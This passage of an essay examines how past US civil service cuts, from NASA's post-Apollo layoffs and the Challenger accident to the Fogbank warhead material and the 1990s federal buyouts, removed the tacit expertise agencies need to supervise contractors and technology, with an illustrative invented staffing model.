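# What Past Civil Service Cuts Show About Keeping the Expertise to Supervise Technology

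## Tacit expertise and how staff cuts remove it

Governments employ people to check the complicated technology they regulate or buy. In the United States, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff inspect civilian reactors, and NASA engineers review the work of the companies that build its spacecraft. Since 2023, a small centre in the Commerce Department has tested frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The companies being checked usually have more staff, more money and more direct knowledge of the technology. To check them effectively, an agency needs supervisory competence, the ability to judge independently whether the technical claims of a developer, contractor or licensee are true.

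Some of that competence is written down in rules, test reports and case files. The rest is tacit expertise, the skill and judgement that people gain through practice and contact with experts, and that documents alone do not pass on. Institutional memory is broader and includes what an organisation's staff and records together retain about past decisions, past failures and the reasons for its rules. The United States has cut its technical civil service several times since the late 1960s. Such cuts remove people but leave the records, so their effect depends a good deal on how much of the competence was written down.

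### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he gave the example of someone who knows perfectly well how to ride a bicycle but cannot tell how they keep their balance. In his account, a skilled person relies on many small particulars to attend to something else, in this case the ride as a whole. Polanyi argued that nobody can rely on a particular in this way and attend to it at the same time, and that focusing on it destroys its meaning. The rider is therefore unsure about, or ignorant of, the particulars that keep the bicycle up.

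Tacit knowledge matters in physics as well as in riding a bicycle. In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the year before. The device was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had made the simpler version once could make another in a few days. Yet in *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reports finding nobody who had got one working from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried.

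The skill of building the laser passed between groups when people visited, telephoned or changed jobs. One group built what they thought was an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to run or say why, and gave up. Even people who had the skill often misjudged what mattered. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very finely. A group that took this seriously found the job impossible. Another British group succeeded completely with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

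Collins's second case is closer to a supervisor's problem, because the physicists had to decide whether to believe another group's results. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away. For about twenty years a group at Moscow State University had reported a Q for sapphire of up to 4 × 10⁸. Until 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured a value above about 5 × 10⁷, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian results. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a Glasgow team that spent a week in Moscow in 1998 and then hosted one of the Russians in its own laboratory. On his second visit, in June 1999, they measured a Q above 10⁸.

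The team's leader said they had mostly learned patience. When several runs gave the same value, they had been tempted to accept it, whereas the Russian would spend days altering the set-up by tiny amounts before he believed a number. They also learned to hang the crystal on a very short thread. A published diagram had always shown a short thread, but readers could easily take the drawing as schematic unless they already knew that the length mattered.

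Collins defines tacit knowledge as what people can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or simply did not, set out in words, formulae or diagrams. Because some of it could have been written down, a decent handover would save some of what an agency's leavers know. Collins describes five kinds. One is trade secrets and details for which a journal has no room. Another is what people can convey only by pointing, and a third is what nobody can fully spell out, like the ability to speak grammatically. The remaining two bear most directly on staff cuts, because an exit interview would miss them. In "mismatched salience", the expert does not realise that the newcomer needs telling, and the newcomer does not know the right question. In "unrecognised knowledge", the expert does something in a certain way without knowing that it matters, and the newcomer picks up the habit without knowing either.

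### From lasers to bombs

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that if designing nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge, a long enough break in practice could erase it. The world might then, they argued, in some sense uninvent the bomb, or at least lose confidence in the bombs it has. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their distinction between tacit knowledge and knowledge that can be passed on "by impersonal means", such as a document or a computer file.

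*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reprints the article, and much of the article's evidence concerns how much harder it was to build an atomic bomb than to understand how one would work. By April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber could lecture new recruits at the Los Alamos laboratory on how the bomb would work. A year earlier J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had guessed that three experienced men and about as many younger ones might solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory called for six theorists, twelve experimentalists, their assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered around 3,000. Most of the difficulty came from tasks that had seemed merely practical, such as casting high explosive without cracks or bubbles.

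Los Alamos had perhaps the most talented group of physicists ever assembled, but it still needed people with experience. Its work on implosion (squeezing the core from all sides with a surrounding shell of explosives) was at first too formal and mathematical. The simple physical intuitions came largely from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist in fluid dynamics with immense experience in the field. In the late 1980s, designers had computer programs, some of them a million lines long, but still had to judge when to trust the output. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs explained 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only half.

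An obvious objection is that anyone who comes later only has to repeat what Los Alamos invented. A physicist whom Collins interviewed about an earlier laser, which took enormous patience to line up, said much the same, "Once you know it will go you can do it." The knowledge that a thing is possible remains after the staff who did it retire. Simulation also improves and can replace some of the lost craft. On this view, the ability comes back after a break in practice, though recovering it takes time and money.

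### Fogbank

The history of Fogbank, the code name for a material used in some US nuclear warheads, is a rough test of whether cuts remove tacit expertise. Its composition and purpose are secret. A plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s and shut down in the 1990s, leaving only a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the warheads, began refurbishing the W76 submarine warhead and needed more Fogbank.

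*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that NNSA knew from the start that Fogbank was one of the programme's highest risks. NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who understood production had retired or left. It considered developing a substitute but dropped the idea, confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant in Texas on standby.

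In August 2009, NNSA denied the common account that it had lost the recipe for Fogbank. Its answers, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), said that it had not forgotten how to make the material either, but acknowledged that retirements had complicated starting again from scratch. The two bodies therefore disagree about how much knowledge NNSA still held, and Fogbank is not a clear example of an agency that kept complete files but lost the skill to use them. If NNSA was right, though, the case for tacit expertise is stronger, because an agency that still had the recipe, a pilot plant and several years' warning produced material it could not use.

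Los Alamos's in-house journal explained that the original purification process had left an impurity in the material, and that a later step depended on it. Nobody had documented, tested or controlled the impurity, because nobody knew that it mattered. The new plant purified the ingredients better and so made a worse product. This closely matches Collins's idea of unrecognised knowledge, and no archive could have recorded it. But no veteran could have warned the new team about the impurity either. The old production line had preserved the ability by continuing to use the original process.

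Accounts differ on how much the loss of staff caused the delay. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, in May 2009, said the delay appeared to confirm that expertise was being lost as Cold War scientists and engineers retired. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, interpreting the same audit, blamed poor planning and managerial incompetence. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, objected that people had used the loss to argue for building new warheads, when the job had only needed some emphasis.

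GAO's conclusions lean towards poor planning as the cause of the delay. The new plant opened about a year behind schedule, almost exactly as late as the programme ran, and NNSA had let work at the pilot plant lapse for lack of money. It seems that the loss of expertise created the risk, and bad management then used up the time NNSA had set aside for relearning. NNSA did relearn how to make Fogbank, and by its own account the new material is as good as the old or better, so "uninvention" is too strong a word.

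Bad work is harder to detect in supervision than in manufacturing. A bad safety review looks just like a good one until something breaks, whereas a bad batch of Fogbank fails its test and everyone finds out.

### What a supervisor does with it

The same audit reports that the Air Force was supposed to review the B61 bomb's design, engineering and testing while NNSA refurbished it. Air Force officials told GAO that the officer in charge lacked the technical and managerial expertise to do this, and so did not pass on significant concerns about the tests. The Air Force did not object to the missing tests until NNSA had finished most of its testing and was preparing for full production. It then demanded more tests, which NNSA planned to complete only after the refurbished bombs were back in the stockpile. GAO does not trace the officer's lack of expertise to any staff cut, so the case is evidence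 only about the effects of missing expertise.

Knowing what to ask is probably the most underrated part of the job. The laser laboratories that Collins visited seldom turned visitors away. They answered questions but volunteered nothing, which let them appear open while withholding whatever visitors did not think to ask about. One physicist said he had told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". An inspector with no hands-on laboratory experience would get accurate answers but might not know what else to ask.

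Tacit expertise also includes noticing that a result looks wrong. The Moscow physicist distrusted a number that had come up several times in a row. Someone at the Canadian laboratory that invented the TEA laser saw that another group's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought quite insignificant. He attributed this to previous experience and, like the physicist, was not following a procedure.

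A supervisor also has to know why a rule exists to waive it safely or defend it. The Fogbank plant was the first new manufacturing facility at its site in thirty years. NNSA and the contractor disagreed about which safety guidelines applied and what they meant, and late in the project NNSA told the contractor to meet stricter ones, which caused further delays. Although the guidelines were all written down, GAO thought that the lack of recent experience in applying them had made problems more likely.

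Reviewers draw on all of this when they stand up to a developer with more resources. The developer can always produce another analysis, and a reviewer who can point to the weak assumption in it is harder to dismiss than one who can only cite the manual. But the close contact that builds such judgement also builds trust. The Glasgow physicists came to trust the Russians within a few days, before they had seen any high value of Q, and went on trusting them after the visitor admitted that a crystal he had left behind was not as good as he had said. Their trust turned out to be justified, but an inspector who works for years beside a company's engineers will tend to form the same kind of trust even when it isn't deserved.

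### How cuts take it away

Hardly anyone sets out to cut expertise. It goes as a side effect of the way governments shrink.

A buyout pays a civil servant to resign or retire, and US agencies relied on buyouts heavily in the 1990s. The offer appeals most to people who are close to a pension or have another job waiting, so agencies tend to lose experienced and employable staff. A hiring freeze instead keeps out people at the start of their careers, while attrition, the ordinary yearly loss to resignation, retirement and death, continues. The damage is slow to show because the missing recruits would have spent years as novices.

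Experts who leave can no longer train their successors. If the Glasgow story is typical, people pass on skills by working long hours at the same bench, and a recruit who arrives after the mentor has left has little but documents to learn from. Cuts can also break up teams even when few people leave. In a reduction in force (RIF), the formal US procedure for laying off civil servants, seniority and veteran status largely decide who stays, and a senior employee whose post disappears may displace a junior one in a different unit. Both units then have someone new to the work. That matters more where no one person has all the knowledge, and MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a complex organisation, rather than particular people, produced the first atomic bombs.

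The last way an agency loses tacit expertise involves no dismissals. The agency moves its hands-on work to contractors and keeps its own staff to review what the contractors send in. The reviewers may be excellent at first because they once did the work themselves, but their successors have only read about it. An agency can maintain a skill without real work to practise on, but doing so costs money. Part of the $24 million that NNSA spent on the idle assembly plant went to maintaining its technicians' skills.

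Losing experienced staff can have some benefits. They pass on bad habits along with good ones, and some of what they know goes out of date. The team that remade Fogbank came to understand the material better than its predecessors had, because it could not copy them.

### An invented example

The timing of these losses is easier to see with numbers. The ones below are invented and describe no real agency.

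Let S(t) be the number of staff in year t whose independent technical judgement the agency can rely on. Each year a fraction a of them leaves. The agency hires h recruits a year, and they take five years to qualify. Then

S(t) = (1 − a) S(t−1) + h(t−5).

With attrition a of 8 per cent and 8 hires a year, the number of qualified staff stays at 100, because 8 leave and 8 trainees qualify each year. The agency also has 40 trainees. In this example, a buyout then removes 30 qualified people in year 0. The agency hires nobody in years 1 to 3 and goes back to hiring 8 a year from year 4.

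| Year | Qualified staff | Trainees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the buyout | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 0, after the buyout | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| 3 | 77 | 16 | 93 |
| 5 | 80 | 16 | 96 |
| 6 | 74 | 24 | 98 |
| 7 | 68 | 32 | 100 |
| 8 | 62 | 40 | 102 |

Over the first five years, the number of qualified staff recovers to about 80 as people hired before the cut continue to qualify. It then falls to about 62 in year 8, because the three cohorts that would have qualified next were never hired. That is five years after the freeze ended, and the number is well below where the buyout left it. Total headcount rises every year from year 3 to year 8, so anyone watching only that figure would conclude that the agency was rebuilding.

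The freeze also causes more of the shortfall than the buyout. Of the shortfall of about 38 in year 8, the buyout accounts for 15 and the freeze for 22 (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). The buyout removed 30 qualified people and the freeze kept out only 24 recruits, but many of the 30 would have left by year 8 anyway. At the normal rate of hiring, the agency does not get back above 80 until year 16.

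If the agency hired faster, taking on 16 trainees a year from year 4, it would by the formula be back to the full 100 qualified staff by year 12. But in year 8 it would have 80 trainees and 62 people qualified to teach them, where it used to have 40 trainees and 100 qualified people. The formula assumes that the trainees would all learn just as well.

That is one of several things the model leaves out. It treats all qualified people as equal, so it doesn't account for the best people being the ones who take a buyout. It also assumes that trainees never quit and that attrition stays at 8 per cent. Overwork after a cut might raise attrition, or it might not, because a buyout uses up retirements that were coming soon anyway. In the model, the agency cannot hire someone from industry who qualifies in two years, or bring back a retiree for a hard case. The amount of work is also fixed, though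 an agency with half as many reactors or rockets to watch may manage well with 62.

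## NASA from the Apollo cuts to the Challenger accident, 1967 to 1986

Companies built most of the hardware for the Apollo Moon landings, but many of the civil servants who checked their work had built rockets themselves. The clearest example is the Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, which managed the Saturn rockets. Its director, Wernher von Braun, and many of his senior staff had come from the Army's missile programme, where government engineers designed, built and tested hardware in their own laboratories and workshops. People at Marshall called this the arsenal system.

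*Between a Rocket and a Hard Place*, a chapter of Andrew Dunar and Stephen Waring's (1999) history of the Marshall Space Flight Center, describes how in-house work there gave way to contracting. Even in the 1960s Marshall's main contractors had up to 42,000 people on its projects, several times the centre's own staff. Von Braun compared his people to the firefighters of a mid-size city, who are essential but have little to do when nothing is burning. In 1968 he told headquarters that he wanted enough engineering skill in-house to "review in depth the design concepts of our stage contractors", as well as their manufacturing and testing methods. To keep that skill, he was moving technicians into testing and quality work that contractors had been doing, and retraining engineers who had gone into management. He was defending a shrinking budget when he wrote this, but it is a fair description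 of the skill needed to supervise contractors and of how he thought engineers kept it.

### Six layoffs in seven years

NASA's civil service peaked in the mid-1960s at about 36,000 people and had fallen to about 22,000 by the early 1980s. Marshall shrank sooner and further than the other large centres, because its work on the Saturn rockets peaked before the rest of Apollo did.

| Date | Marshall civil servants | Kind of figure |
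|---|---|---|
| January 1968 | 6,386 | Target of the first RIF |
| October 1970 | 5,804 | Target of the second RIF |
| June 1972 | 5,377 | Staff after the fourth RIF |
| Fiscal year 1974 | 4,564 | Ceiling set by headquarters |
| 1975 | 4,100 | Staff |
| 1978 | 3,760 | Staff |

The 1978 figure was less than half the 1966 peak. NASA's Houston centre was 57 per cent as large as Marshall in 1965 and 89 per cent as large in 1975.

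Von Braun learned of the first reduction in force (RIF) on 9 November 1967, after the first Saturn V flight that day. Congress had cut the budget that paid salaries, and Marshall had to lose 700 posts, half held by engineers and half by technicians and manual workers. The personnel office expected to move another 1,300 people between jobs to fill the gaps, nearly two for every post lost.

The employees' union sued, arguing that Marshall could not lay off civil servants while contractors' staff did the same work, and a court stopped the RIF two days before it was to start. The two sides then agreed to cancel most of the notices, and Marshall dismissed 57 people. It still lost 787 by May 1968, many through retirement or transfer. No scientist or engineer was forced out, but 145 left by choice during the RIF, more than twice the usual number, and 113 of them were under 40.

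Marshall lost its young engineers more to the threat of layoffs than to the layoffs themselves. The reduction-in-force rules made the threat worse, because the newest recruits would be the first to go in any later round, and rumours of another round were already circulating. Marshall also replaced only one in fourteen of the people it lost that year, the lowest rate of any NASA centre. It later estimated that it had missed its planned mix of skills by 47 per cent.

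Headquarters ordered more RIFs at Marshall in 1970, 1971, 1972 and 1973, and a sixth followed in fiscal year 1974. In the years for which Dunar and Waring give figures, each RIF removed about 100 to 200 people. By the summer of 1972, the average age of the staff had risen by three years since the first RIF. With no hiring or departures, it would have risen by about four and a half years, so Marshall had nearly stopped hiring.

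Long experience didn't always protect people either. In 1970 seven members of von Braun's original German team lost their jobs. They had no American military service to protect them, and six had never converted to regular civil service status. In the same round Marshall rewrote job descriptions to make similar jobs look different, which let managers choose whom to dismiss regardless of seniority or veteran status. NASA also tried "over-RIFing", cutting more posts than necessary to make room for recruits, but the next round of cuts eliminated the vacancies.

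### From building to monitoring

The arsenal system formally ended in May 1974, when Rocco Petrone announced that Marshall could no longer manufacture, inspect and check out major hardware in-house. Headquarters had sent him to run the centre the year before. He also reorganised the laboratories to remove duplication. Each had been nearly self-sufficient, with "a little of every other lab in it", as one planner put it. The workshops suffered most. The engineer George McDonough recalled that "our shops went, our technicians went".

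Eberhard Rees, who had succeeded von Braun in 1970, warned headquarters of this in December 1972. He said Marshall had reached the minimum acceptable number of civil servants. If the cuts went on, he argued, NASA would lose the skills it needed to evaluate and monitor contractors, and industry would end up deciding the country's future in space. But a month earlier he had assured his employees that "our in-house capability remains". Rees had reasons to sound worried to headquarters and calm to his staff, so neither statement is strong evidence on its own.

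His colleagues' later recollections mostly support the warning. William Lucas, who directed Marshall from 1974 to 1986, said that giving up in-house building had weakened the centre and left the government "more nearly a captive of industry". One senior engineer retired in 1972 because he did not want to "push paper". James Kingsbury, who helped plan the 1974 reorganisation, disagreed. He thought the arsenal system had been a luxury of the boom years, and that losing both it and the support contractors had made Marshall's engineers less complacent and more self-reliant.

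In *Inside NASA* (1993), Howard McCurdy, a scholar of public administration, found a similar change in culture across the agency. NASA's founders had believed in hands-on work, extensive testing and strong in-house laboratories. By the late 1980s many employees still held those beliefs but thought the agency had handed too much of its technical work to contractors. McCurdy attributed the change to the agency's age and its growing bureaucracy as well as to contracting.

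All of this is testimony from people who had worked at NASA, many of whom missed the old system. It shows convincingly that the work changed. It is harder to establish whether Marshall's engineers became worse at judging contractors, since nobody tested them before and after. Marshall went on to manage Skylab, the first American space station, and diversified into telescopes and other science projects, which probably saved it when headquarters considered closing it in 1975 and 1977.

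### The Saturn V plans

Marshall kept the Saturn V drawings on microfilm, and the federal archives near Atlanta hold a large collection of Saturn records. The popular story that NASA lost or destroyed the plans is false. Building another Saturn V would still be very hard, because the suppliers, tooling and trained workforce are gone.

Around 2013, young engineers at Marshall took apart an F-1, the engine that powered the Saturn V's first stage, to learn what they could for a new launcher. They had the drawings, but these did not fully describe the engine. Workers in the 1960s had built each F-1 largely by hand, with small adjustments that nobody recorded. The engineers scanned the parts to find out what those workers had actually made, and they got the gas generator, which drives the engine's pumps, to fire again on a test stand.

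This case resembles Fogbank, but the loss was less severe. The drawings were incomplete from the start, and layoffs and retirements removed the people who could have filled in the gaps. The engines survived, though, and a small team with modern instruments recovered much of what it needed from them.

### The silent safety programme

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped from one of the two solid rocket boosters because a pair of rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint between two segments of the casing. Thiokol, a company in Utah, made the boosters' motors, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised its work.

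President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate. The commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) has a chapter headed "The Silent Safety Program", which describes the commissioners' surprise that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff in many hours of testimony. The commissioners concluded that cuts to the safety, reliability and quality assurance workforce at Marshall and headquarters had "seriously limited capability". At Marshall, this workforce had shrunk while flights were increasing. NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982 and apparently thought that routine flights would need less checking.

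In 1986 the Chief Engineer at headquarters, who was responsible for safety, reliability and quality assurance across NASA, had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25 per cent of their time on reliability, maintainability and quality assurance for the shuttle and another spent 10 per cent, together about a third of one person's time. These figures cover only one office in one year. The chapter gives no count of safety staff at Marshall or headquarters before and after the cuts, so it does not show how large the cuts were.

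The Rogers Commission showed that NASA's safety staff failed to look for trends in failures, an ordinary part of reliability work. In the shuttle's first nine flights, NASA found only one damaged or leaking O-ring in the joints between booster segments, known as field joints. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half the missions had such damage. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, said afterwards that anyone who had assembled the data properly would have seen the trend, which "just jumps off the page at you".

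More people might not have fixed this. Bunn reported to the director of Science and Engineering, who oversaw the development of the hardware Bunn was supposed to check. The Houston centre had plenty of safety engineers, but they lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware. In 1983 NASA also stopped requiring Marshall to report many safety problems to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston, a change that Houston's director of safety had submitted.

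In *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), the House Committee on Science and Technology said that a decade of cuts had harmed NASA's oversight of safety work, and that the agency had come to depend on contractors and the Defense Department for much of it. NASA maintained that its staffing had been adequate. The committee was "not assured" that NASA still had enough technical expertise to run the shuttle, but judged the record too weak for a formal finding. It added that cuts do harm when they fall on crucial areas, and that a smaller headquarters staff could still spot problems.

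The committee reported that 7,739 people left NASA between fiscal years 1981 and 1985, of whom 2,699 were engineers. NASA was also hiring, so its net losses were smaller, but it had trouble replacing people. It could offer a new engineering graduate $23,170 a year, when private firms were paying $27,000 to $29,000. About half of those who left were officially retiring, though NASA knew that many of them took better-paid jobs in industry.

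### Engineers who saw the danger

Marshall's engineers found the flaw in the joint about eight years before it destroyed Challenger, which is the main difficulty with blaming the accident on lost expertise. Dunar and Waring's *The Challenger Accident*, another chapter of their history, describes the sequence of events in detail.

NASA had chosen Thiokol largely because it was cheap. According to the Rogers Commission, the officials who chose it thought the technical weaknesses in its proposal were easy to correct. Thiokol based its booster on the Titan III, a very reliable Air Force rocket. In September 1977 engineers pressurised a motor casing with fluid to 50 per cent above ignition pressure. The casing bulged, the joint opened, and both O-rings leaked. Thiokol had expected the pressure to squeeze the two sides of the joint together.

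Thiokol answered that the rings had leaked only towards the end of 20 pressure cycles, and that no flight would put them through that many. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, didn't accept this and recommended a redesign. In January 1978 he and his superior, John Miller, warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". A year later they called the design "completely unacceptable". Ray also visited the company that supplied the O-rings, whose engineers were surprised that the seal had worked as well as it had.

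Two government engineers distrusted a contractor's explanation, knew which outside experts to ask, and were right. Technically skilled supervisors are needed for this kind of judgment, and the two engineers had kept that ability through a decade of layoffs. Their managers overruled them, mainly because full-scale test firings of the motor kept succeeding without leaks.

Those managers also trusted Thiokol more than their own laboratory. Marshall's specialists knew liquid-fuelled rockets, while solid rockets were Thiokol's field. "We were not able to assess the details of what they were doing", Lucas told Dunar and Waring. The layoffs had not caused this gap in supervisory competence, because solid rockets had never been Marshall's speciality. An arsenal system might have closed it by having government engineers build and test their own solid motor. George Hardy, who managed the booster project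 in the 1970s, thought NASA had tested the motor too little and too mildly compared with the Saturn rockets, and had saved money in the short term by testing fewer parts separately. This suggests that lost budgets and lost hands-on work weakened supervision at least as much as lost staff did.

### How damage became acceptable

Once the shuttle was flying, the joint's record got worse and Marshall's standards loosened. Originally, hot gas was not supposed to burn the O-rings at all. In February 1984, it burned away 0.050 inches of a ring that was 0.250 inches thick. For the next flight, engineers calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and in laboratory tests a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches gone. Marshall accepted this margin of 0.005 inches and recommended launch.

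In April 1985 an O-ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, failed to seal and eroded by 0.171 inches, when engineers had expected at most 0.070. Marshall imposed a formal bar on further launches, but the booster project's manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it for each of the next six flights, including Challenger's last. Mulloy later said that by then "the risk of O-ring erosion was accepted and indeed expected", so it no longer counted as an anomaly that had to be resolved before the next launch.

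The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. A group departs slightly from its own standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard, from which the group then departs again. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that Marshall's managers had followed NASA's procedures, had thought each step reasonable when they took it, and had not knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), written after NASA lost a second shuttle, uses Vaughan's phrase in the title of a section on both accidents.

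The House Committee on Science and Technology gave more weight to the schedule, finding that NASA's push to reach 24 flights a year had directly contributed to unsafe operations. It admitted that Congress had helped create this pressure. Thiokol's contract added similar pressure, since from 1983 the company's fee depended on keeping costs down, with penalties only for late delivery or an accident.

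The two accounts are compatible up to a point. Pressure to fly explains why NASA planned to spend 27 months fixing the joint without grounding the fleet. It explains less well why experienced engineers thought flying was safe. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on the whole history of O-ring damage. Everyone in the room had a technical background, and nobody recommended stopping flights. The committee took this as a sign that NASA's senior technical staff had not understood or accepted how serious the problem was. It blamed the accident on an underlying cause, several years of poor technical decisions.

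### How much the loss of staff explains

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers asked for a delay because they thought cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint. The forecast for launch time was 29 degrees Fahrenheit, and the coldest previous launch, at 53 degrees, had produced some of the worst damage. Marshall's managers replied in a teleconference that gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75 degrees, and that the evidence did not show that cold mattered. After discussing it privately for half an hour, Thiokol's executives overruled their engineers. Bob Ebeling, one of the engineers, told his daughter on the drive to work the next morning that there would be "a catastrophic event", The Public's Radio reported in *40 years after Challenger*.

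In the 1970s Marshall's engineers had warned about the joint, and Thiokol, the contractor, had reassured them. In 1986 the roles were reversed, with Thiokol's engineers giving the warning and Marshall's managers demanding proof. Ben Powers, a motor engineer at Marshall, agreed with Thiokol's engineers and told his superiors so, but nobody passed his objection on. Nobody invited the safety staff to the teleconference. A larger safety office might not have changed that, because the omission reflects the staff's standing more than their numbers.

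The data to settle the argument existed. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. By Dunar and Waring's count, all four flights below 63 degrees had O-ring problems in the field joints, against three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above. Seven flights in all therefore had problems. If temperature had made no difference, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among those seven is

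C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626,

or about 1 in 300. The calculation benefits from hindsight, since someone had to choose where to divide the cold flights from the warm ones. But even a simple plot would have made the pattern hard to dismiss.

Drawing the right plot would also have taken some judgement. The engineers on the call pooled damage to the field joints with damage to the nozzle joints, which had a different cause. Before each flight, technicians checked the seals by pumping gas between the two O-rings, and at higher pressures this blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from the flame. As NASA raised the test pressure from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle joint damage rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent. In the pooled data, the effect of cold almost disappeared.

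The loss of staff most plausibly mattered here. An experienced reliability engineer with enough time and no launch schedule to meet might well have looked at the joints separately and seen both patterns during 1985. The cuts at Marshall and headquarters made it less likely that NASA had such a person. But the engineers who worked on the motor full-time had the same data and did not see the patterns either. Thiokol was also not short of people, since it employed 2,500 engineers, but it assigned only five of them full-time to fixing the O-rings.

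The Space Review's *Protecting the space workforce*, an opinion piece against later cuts, lists Challenger among the results of the inexperience that followed the layoffs of the 1970s, but offers no evidence for the link. The history of the joint suggests that the cuts played a smaller role. Staff losses probably weakened the last check that might have caught the worsening trend, and the end of in-house building may have made Marshall more willing to defer to its contractor. Neither change explains why managers disregarded the engineers they still had, first Ray and Miller in the 1970s and then Powers on the night before the launch.

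## The federal downsizing of the 1990s and what it did to agencies

The next large cut reached almost every federal agency, and its designers thought it would improve the government as well as shrink it. In March 1993 President Bill Clinton announced the National Performance Review, a six-month study of how federal agencies worked, led by Vice President Al Gore. That September Gore's task force recommended cutting 252,000 civilian jobs. Unlike Marshall's managers, who had cut staff in the 1970s because headquarters told them to, the task force had a theory about which jobs the government could do without.

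### The case against controllers

The task force's *1993 Report* argued that rules, and the people who enforced them, kept civil servants from doing their work. The managers of one national forest in Oregon had 53 separate budgets and estimated that tracking the spending took at least 30 days a year. Mechanics at naval bases had to order every spare part through a central purchasing office, which could keep a vehicle in the shop for a month, so the Navy bought 10 per cent more vehicles than it needed.

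The task force counted about 700,000 people, a third of all federal civilians, whose job was to manage, check or audit others. Their pay and benefits cost $35 billion a year, and the task force thought these management and control structures were twice the size they should be. Removing 252,000 posts would cut the civilian workforce outside the postal service by almost 12 per cent and bring it below two million for the first time since 1966. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Reinvention Has Not Ended the "Era of Big Government"*, the White House expected these cuts to provide $40 billion of the $108 billion it promised to save over five years.

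A companion report, *Streamlining Management Control*, treated checking as overhead because it produces no services. In the decade after 1980, the executive branch had grown by 7 per cent, its financial management staff by 27 per cent and its procurement staff by 60 per cent. The checking had failed to prevent some of the government's worst scandals, in the savings and loan industry, at the housing department and at the Defense Department. The task force wanted to keep controls but have the people who did the work, and their immediate supervisors, do most of the checking.

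The point about scandals is a good one, because adding checkers doesn't necessarily improve checking. But "management control" was a very broad category. It included supervisors, headquarters staff, and specialists in personnel, budgeting, accounting, auditing and acquisition (the government's word for buying things). Some of these people controlled other civil servants, for example by approving a colleague's new calculator, while others controlled contractors, for example by negotiating with a missile manufacturer. Both groups counted as overhead.

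The National Performance Review proposed to halve the cost of these structures within five years and to raise the number of employees per supervisor from 7 to 15, though it admitted that it had no clear measure of how many controllers there were. It preferred to offer buyouts broadly, not only to people in the jobs it wanted to cut. If a scientist left, an administrator whose own post was disappearing could retrain and move into a vacancy elsewhere. This would help avoid layoffs, but it meant accepting from the start that the government would lose some people it needed.

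### Who took the buyouts

Congress passed the Federal Workforce Restructuring Act in March 1994. It raised the target for cuts to 272,900 full-time posts by fiscal year 1999 and set a ceiling on the size of the workforce for each year until then. It did not require agencies to cut any particular kind of job.

The Act let agencies outside the Defense Department pay an employee up to $25,000 to resign or retire, in most cases by 31 March 1995. Anyone who came back to a government job within five years generally had to repay the money. The government had to give up a post for every buyout, so refilling one job meant leaving another empty. The Defense Department had been offering buyouts under an earlier law since January 1993, and it paid for about 71 per cent of the 112,500 buyouts the government had made by September 1995.

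GAO's *Federal Downsizing* (1996) examined the first 82,771 buyouts. About 40 per cent went to people taking ordinary retirement and 32 per cent to people retiring early. Only 11 per cent went to people who resigned, and the records left nearly all of the rest unclassified.

Many of the retirees would have left soon anyway, and some had stayed longer than they meant to. Departures fell by about 20 per cent while Congress was considering buyouts, then rose by 35 per cent in fiscal year 1994. One agency said its attrition had almost stopped for two or three years because people were waiting for the money. The totals therefore overstate how many departures the buyouts caused. But the buyouts probably concentrated departures into a shorter period, which left experienced staff less time to train their replacements.

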